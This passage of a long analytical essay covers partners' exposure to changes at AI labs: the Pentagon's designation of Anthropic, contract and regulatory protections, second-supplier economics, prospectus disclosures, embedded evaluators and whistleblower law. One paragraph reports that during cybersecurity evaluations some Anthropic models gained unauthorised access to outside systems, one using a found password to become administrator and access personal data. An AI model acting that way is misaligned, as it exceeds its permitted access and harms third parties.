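The public statements better explain why the government went so much further than that. Officials had used Claude under the same two limits for about two years and praised it. Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in records from before the dispute reached the press. By then Amodei had published a long essay on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had discussed them with The New York Times. In his memo, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Yet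 on 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. It is hard to see why he would have wanted an agreement if he thought the company might sabotage military systems.

But Hegseth's ultimatum would have let Anthropic avoid the designation by accepting the clause, which suggests that he wanted the clause. He also made the threat two days before Amodei's public refusal, though after weeks of press coverage. Lin noted that the government's lawyers later described the risk as existing whatever the contract said, but they were defending a lawsuit by then, so their argument is weaker evidence of what Hegseth wanted in February. The contract term probably started the conflict, and the public quarrel probably made the punishment harsher.

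Amodei's most provocative remarks came out too late to have caused the designation. In a staff memo that The Information published on 4 March, he called some public statements by OpenAI and the Pentagon "straight up lies" and suggested that Anthropic was out of favour partly for not supporting Trump. According to daily.dev's *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei apologised for the memo and promised to keep supplying Claude to the military during any transition.

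The dispute had little to do with Amodei's honesty. Hegseth accused him of "duplicity", but the emails in the court record were respectful, and Amodei had defended the same two limits in private and in public. When officials said they could not trust Anthropic, they seem to have meant that they could not be sure it would go along with them. A partner would not have discovered this risk by checking Amodei's reputation for honesty.

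With quieter leadership, Anthropic might have lost the contract but avoided the designation. But a chief executive who has publicly defended a limit cannot easily drop it without other customers noticing, which makes the limit more believable. Staff turnover at Anthropic would not have warned partners of the ban, but a defence contractor that compared Hegseth's order of 9 January with Anthropic's military terms could have seen seven weeks beforehand that the two were incompatible.

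### How customers, rivals and the public reacted

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic after the ban, many worried about being associated with the company. About the same number of OpenAI customers had approached Anthropic when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, so the damage spread beyond defence.

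Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of the Pentagon contract. Anthropic made this estimate for a lawsuit, so it had reason to emphasise the harm. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had already blocked most of the restrictions. The number of million-dollar customers in Anthropic's later prospectus suggests that large businesses did not leave in great numbers.

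Contractors had trouble finding out what the government had banned. Hegseth's post seemed to prohibit any dealings with Anthropic, but the government's lawyers conceded that no law gave him that power. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that the government told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under the older law, contractors could even use it as a general tool to write software for a national security system.

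The separate designation under the newer law still barred Claude from specific defence contracts, as JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explained in April. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers in Law360, advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products. For a company that uses Claude little, stopping may be cheaper than proving which of its projects have used it.

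Parts of the government wanted Anthropic back within two months. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials on 17 April, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. These agencies evidently gave more weight to a strong enough product than to the president's promise never to do business with Anthropic again.

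Rival labs gained from the ban, but many of their employees opposed it. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) described OpenAI as taking Anthropic's place. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Irpan's *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (2026) stressed that everyone signed in a personal capacity, and noted that Microsoft had filed its own corporate brief. Microsoft was supporting a competitor of OpenAI, which it partly owns. Any supplier that might refuse a government demand had reason to fear the precedent.

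That fear grew later, when the Commerce Department imposed an export ban on Anthropic because it considered the technology too dangerous for foreign use. Lawfare reported that competitors worried about facing similarly arbitrary measures. For customers outside the United States, an export ban is a more direct threat than the Pentagon's designation, because it can cut off their access to a model even if they have a good relationship with the lab.

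Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. case, and one, Thayer's, supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included former judges, retired military officers, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians. This coalition was unusually broad, but people who file legal briefs are not typical of the public. In April, weeks after the president had attacked Anthropic by name, half of US adults still did not know who Amodei was.

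## How partners protect themselves against changes at a lab

A partner may be unable to prevent a change at its lab, but it can prepare in advance to limit the disruption. Federal agencies could not refuse the order to remove Claude, and OpenAI's customers had no say when its board dismissed Altman. Banks have more practice at this kind of preparation than most buyers, because regulators hold them responsible for work they outsource.

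### What financial regulators expect

The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued in 2023, gives banks non-binding principles for choosing and supervising suppliers. The regulators want banks to take the most care over "critical activities", such as those whose failure could seriously hurt customers, but each bank decides which of its activities are critical. A bank can therefore take much less care over a model that summarises meetings than over the same model used to detect fraud.

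Before signing with a supplier, a bank should look at the experience of the supplier's key people and at the plans for replacing them. In the contract, it can ask for notice of mergers and of "key personnel changes" that might affect the work. Once the service is running, the bank's monitoring should include changes in key personnel, according to a summary by the accounting firm KPMG.

The people who matter under this guidance are those connected with the service the bank buys, whether or not they are famous. A bank that uses Gemini to answer customers' questions had little reason to act when John Jumper, best known for his work on proteins, left Google DeepMind. A bank with a large, heavily negotiated OpenAI contract had more reason to act when four sales and commercial executives left OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

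The regulators accept that some suppliers will not answer a bank's questions. When that happens, the bank should record what it could not find out and consider extra controls or a different supplier. A bank with little bargaining power can negotiate jointly with other banks. Joint negotiation could work well with AI labs, since there are few of them and many banks want similar terms.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has bound banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Under *Chapter V*, as published by Hannes Snellman, a firm remains "fully responsible" for its legal duties when it uses an outside technology supplier, so it can't shift responsibility for a failure to a lab. *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (Springlex, 2022) requires the contract to set out both sides' rights and duties, including the promised service levels, in one written document.

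For critical functions, DORA also requires the supplier to report any development that could materially affect its ability to deliver the service. This is broader than a clause about named people. The threat by 747 OpenAI employees to resign in November 2023 would almost certainly have required a report, though such a clause would have named very few of them.

Financial firms also need a tested exit plan for moving these functions to another supplier. The Dutch financial markets regulator, AFM, says the plan must allow for disruption, a fall in quality and an early end to the agreement. A fall in quality is easy to miss with an AI model, because an update can make the answers worse while the service keeps running.

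A partner needs an exit plan as well as the right to end its contract. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* relays a warning from Copla, a compliance company, that a firm with that right can still be "stuck in practice". Copla has a commercial interest in saying so, but the warning is plainly true of a company whose product works with only one model.

European supervisors oversee some technology suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. A European bank that buys Claude through Amazon therefore has a contract with a supervised company, but the supervisors do not directly oversee Anthropic, which trains the model.

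### Contract terms and who can get them

DORA gives European banks more leverage in negotiations, because a lab that wants their business has to accept certain terms. Other buyers get only the terms they can negotiate. The last column of the table is a judgement, since large customers' contracts are rarely public.

| Term | What it gives the buyer | Main gap | Who can probably get it |
|---|---|---|---|
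| Notice of model retirement | Time to test a replacement | The move may take longer than the notice | Everyone, on the lab's published terms |
| Incident reporting | Early warning of a breach or failure | The deadline usually starts when the lab notices | Most businesses, for breaches of their own data; large or regulated buyers, for more |
| Change of control | A right to leave if another company buys the lab | A mass hiring may not count | Large customers and investors |
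| Key person | A right to leave or renegotiate if a named person goes | The buyer still needs a model | Investors and a few very large partners |
| Transition period | Continued service after the contract ends | No use if the lab has failed | Large or regulated buyers |
| Escrow | A copy of the product if the lab fails | The buyer must be able to run it | Almost nobody, for a frontier model |

Notice before a model is retired is the easiest term to get, but it may be too short. Anthropic has promised developers at least 60 days' notice, or just under nine weeks, before it retires a public model. A software company that needs 12 weeks to adapt its product would need to negotiate for longer notice or find ways to move faster.

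The Hugging Face attack exposed a weakness in incident clauses. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, so a partner whose contract required notice within 72 hours of discovery might not have been warned until the tenth day.

An incident may also harm organisations that have no contract with the lab. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. An incident clause would have helped those organisations only if they were customers.

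A change-of-control clause would probably have covered SpaceX's purchase of xAI, but might not have covered Microsoft's mass hiring from Inflection. A customer of a young lab could ask for a clause that also applies if the lab loses most of the team behind the product.

Control of Anthropic could change without a sale or a mass hiring. The founders' special share will carry 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but the Long-Term Benefit Trust takes over once enough founders leave. A contract clause that covers only a sale would not apply to that change.

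Key-person clauses, common in investment funds, often let investors stop contributing new money if a named manager leaves. They suit customers less well than investors, because a customer's product will still need a model the next day. A lab also has good reason to refuse them. If many contracts named the same executive, one resignation would let all those customers leave at once, and the executive could use that threat to demand more pay. A customer would do better to ask for a named technical contact and a deadline for replacing that person.

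In software escrow, a neutral third party holds a copy of the software and releases it under agreed conditions. The US regulators suggest considering it in case a supplier becomes insolvent. For an AI model, the copy would have to include the weights, which are a lab's most valuable asset and a target for thieves, so a lab is unlikely to agree. A customer wanting this protection could use a model with published weights, such as Thinking Machines' Inkling, as a backup.

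Some customers evidently have bargaining power. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra contractual protections. A small business that signs up online must accept the published terms, but it can avoid a long commitment. Mills notes that Anthropic's customers can reduce their usage relatively quickly. A buyer that promises several years of spending in return for a discount gives up some of that freedom.

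### Buying from more than one lab

Microsoft's Copilot assistant originally relied on OpenAI's models. In September 2025 Microsoft announced that it was adding Anthropic as a supplier. Business users could now choose Claude for writing research reports and building AI agents, though OpenAI's models remained the default. Two months later Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

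Adding Anthropic as a second supplier gave Microsoft more choice but also created complications. At first Claude ran outside Microsoft's systems, so companies that turned it on sent data to another supplier under separate terms. Microsoft and Anthropic also came to depend on each other. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that Anthropic relies on a small number of customers, including Microsoft, for much of its revenue. If Anthropic failed, Microsoft could lose a model, a major cloud customer and its investment at the same time.

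For most buyers, the main burden of using a second supplier is keeping their product able to run on either lab's models. Developers often adjust the wording of a prompt, the written instructions that a product sends to a model, until one particular model behaves correctly. The code that lets the model search a database or send an email may follow one lab's format. A customer that has paid a lab to train its model further on the customer's own data usually can't take that version elsewhere. A platform like Walmart's, which can swap one model for another, makes switching easier, but its owner must either avoid features that only one lab offers or maintain two versions of the product.

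Tests are the best place to start. Suppose an insurer keeps 500 old claims with answers that its experts have checked. It can run them through another lab's model in an afternoon and see which kinds of claim the model gets wrong. The same tests will catch a bad update from its current lab, so they are useful even if the insurer never switches. The insurer has to keep adding new claims, because a model that handles last year's correctly may fail on this year's.

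A backup that has never handled live work may fail when the buyer needs it. Sending it perhaps 5% of ordinary requests would keep the accounts and permissions working and give staff some practice.

Capacity is harder to guarantee because, if a large lab failed, many of its customers would turn to the same few competitors, as more than 100 did over one weekend in 2023. According to Ortutay, Anthropic warns that it may be unable to serve its customers adequately if it cannot get enough computing power. A buyer with critical work may therefore need to pay for reserved capacity. It should also check where each model runs, since OpenAI and Anthropic both buy computing power from Amazon and a fault there could affect both.

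### When a second supplier pays for itself

Consider an invented company that loses $2 million for each week its AI service is down. Without a tested second supplier, it would need 12 weeks to recover and lose $24 million. With one, it would need two weeks and lose $4 million. The second supplier therefore saves $20 million per outage and costs $0.6 million a year. If p is the yearly chance of an outage, the second supplier pays for itself when

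p × $20 million > $0.6 million,

which means when p is above 3%. At a 10% chance, the company would save an average of $2 million a year for its $0.6 million. At 1% it would save only $0.2 million.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumption | Average saving per outage | Chance at which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $20 million | 3% |
| One outage in four affects both suppliers | $15 million | 4% |
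| The prepared switch takes six weeks, not two | $12 million | 5% |
| The second supplier costs $1.5 million a year | $20 million | 7.5% |
| An outage costs $50,000 a week | $0.5 million | Never |

In the last row, the company would lose money on the second supplier even if an outage were certain every year. It might do better to keep a good set of tests and accept a slower switch. But if a $24 million loss would bankrupt a company, it might sensibly pay for a second supplier even if the chance of an outage were below 3%, for the same reason that people insure their houses.

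Nobody can estimate the chance of such an outage very accurately. A 3% yearly chance means about one outage every 33 years, and ChatGPT is only four years old. A lab with a 5% yearly chance would still have about an 81% chance of getting through four years without an outage, so a clean record is weak evidence of whether the true figure is 1% or 5%. A company outside the United States might reasonably assume a higher figure than an American company would, because an export ban could cut it off from an American lab.

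### What a share prospectus reveals

A partner can learn about some of these dangers from the prospectus a lab publishes when it sells shares. US law requires the company to describe the main risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus and 38 in SpaceX's, which has more than 250 pages. Companies have a legal incentive to mention everything that might go wrong, so the longer list does not mean that Anthropic is riskier.

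The warnings about people are among the least informative. Like most companies, Anthropic warns that it might fail to retain key staff, and Nolan notes that it also lists Amodei's reputation as a risk. A partner would learn more from the number of senior researchers who left in the past year.

SpaceX was more specific about Musk. Moneywise's *SpaceX's IPO filing has a whopping 38 pages of risk factors* lists him among the company's biggest dangers, and Washington Technology reported that SpaceX calls him the "driving force" behind its success but has no key-person insurance on him. Such a policy would pay SpaceX if he died but wouldn't keep Grok running, so the lack of one should worry shareholders more than customers.

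Anthropic's financial warnings suggest that weak sales could eventually interrupt its service. Some of its computing contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls. According to Mills, missing certain obligations could put the company in default on other agreements and threaten its access to computing.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's computing commitments had reached $895.4 billion by its amended filing in November. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate, though revenue is growing. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion, which makes a missed payment unlikely in the near future.

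Rijo reports that the amended filing also showed an operating loss of $567 million at Anthropic in the third quarter, after a $974 million profit in the second. Mowshowitz had relayed a reported "adjusted" operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, which would mean a profit of about $1.8 billion, but adjusted figures leave out some costs. A partner that relied on the adjusted margin would have thought the quarter was profitable.

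Anthropic warned that no single insurer could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident, and that the entire insurance industry might not be able to either. That limits the value of any promise to compensate customers, because a lab can pay only what it and its insurers have.

A prospectus may still omit what a partner most wants to know. SpaceX's filing did not mention the departures of xAI's founders. Bloomberg reported that the filing referred only to "changes in personnel", in a general passage about combining the businesses SpaceX had bought.

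### Assessors inside the labs

Outside assessors can check some claims that a partner would otherwise have to take on trust. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

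OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the AI research group Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

These arrangements make a chief executive's honesty less important, because an assessor with enough access can routinely check executives' claims, as Murati once did. A partner can use the assessor's findings without knowing anyone at the lab.

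The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, however, because examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot send them away, while METR works at Anthropic with the company's consent. Giving an assessor access also doesn't oblige a lab to act on the findings. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company will accept embedded evaluators whatever its competitors do, but agrees to slow down only if the whole industry does.

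Redactions and delays could both weaken a report. Readers can't tell whether a redacted paragraph contained a trade secret or the most worrying result, though assessors could help by stating whether the redactions affect their conclusions. Delays matter because labs replace models quickly. OpenAI shelved one model in September and released another in November, so a report published two months late might describe a model that many customers no longer used. OpenAI can only request a delay, so the effect on reports will depend on how often the assessors agree.

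METR now works inside both companies, which should make them easier to compare. But if it overlooks a kind of problem at one, it may well overlook the same kind at the other. It has also hired Joe Benton from Anthropic's safety team. Former employees know where to look for problems, but they may share some of their old colleagues' assumptions.

Assessors at either lab mainly look for weak safeguards and dangerous behaviour by models. A customer is unlikely to learn from the assessors' reports whether the lab will raise prices or retire the model the customer uses.

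### Legal protection for staff who speak up

Employees may know about dangers that fall outside an assessor's scope. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some of those who report them. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting concerns if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

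The Act makes it easier for these employees to win in court. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it had legitimate reasons to dismiss the employee anyway.

The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, might not have qualified. Korbak, Wang and Balesni probably had qualifying jobs at OpenAI, but the Act protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, not to an outside evaluator such as METR. It might therefore have been little help to Korbak, who said OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR.

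SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The Act exempts these reports from the state's public records law, so customers will see only the anonymised summaries that the office will publish from 2027. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million, which is small relative to OpenAI's revenue of about $1 million every 11 minutes.

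The Act does not protect an employee who discloses that a lab is about to close a product or has sold more capacity than it can supply. Securities law may protect someone who reports that the lab is misleading investors about this. A customer therefore has to rely on its contract and exit plan.
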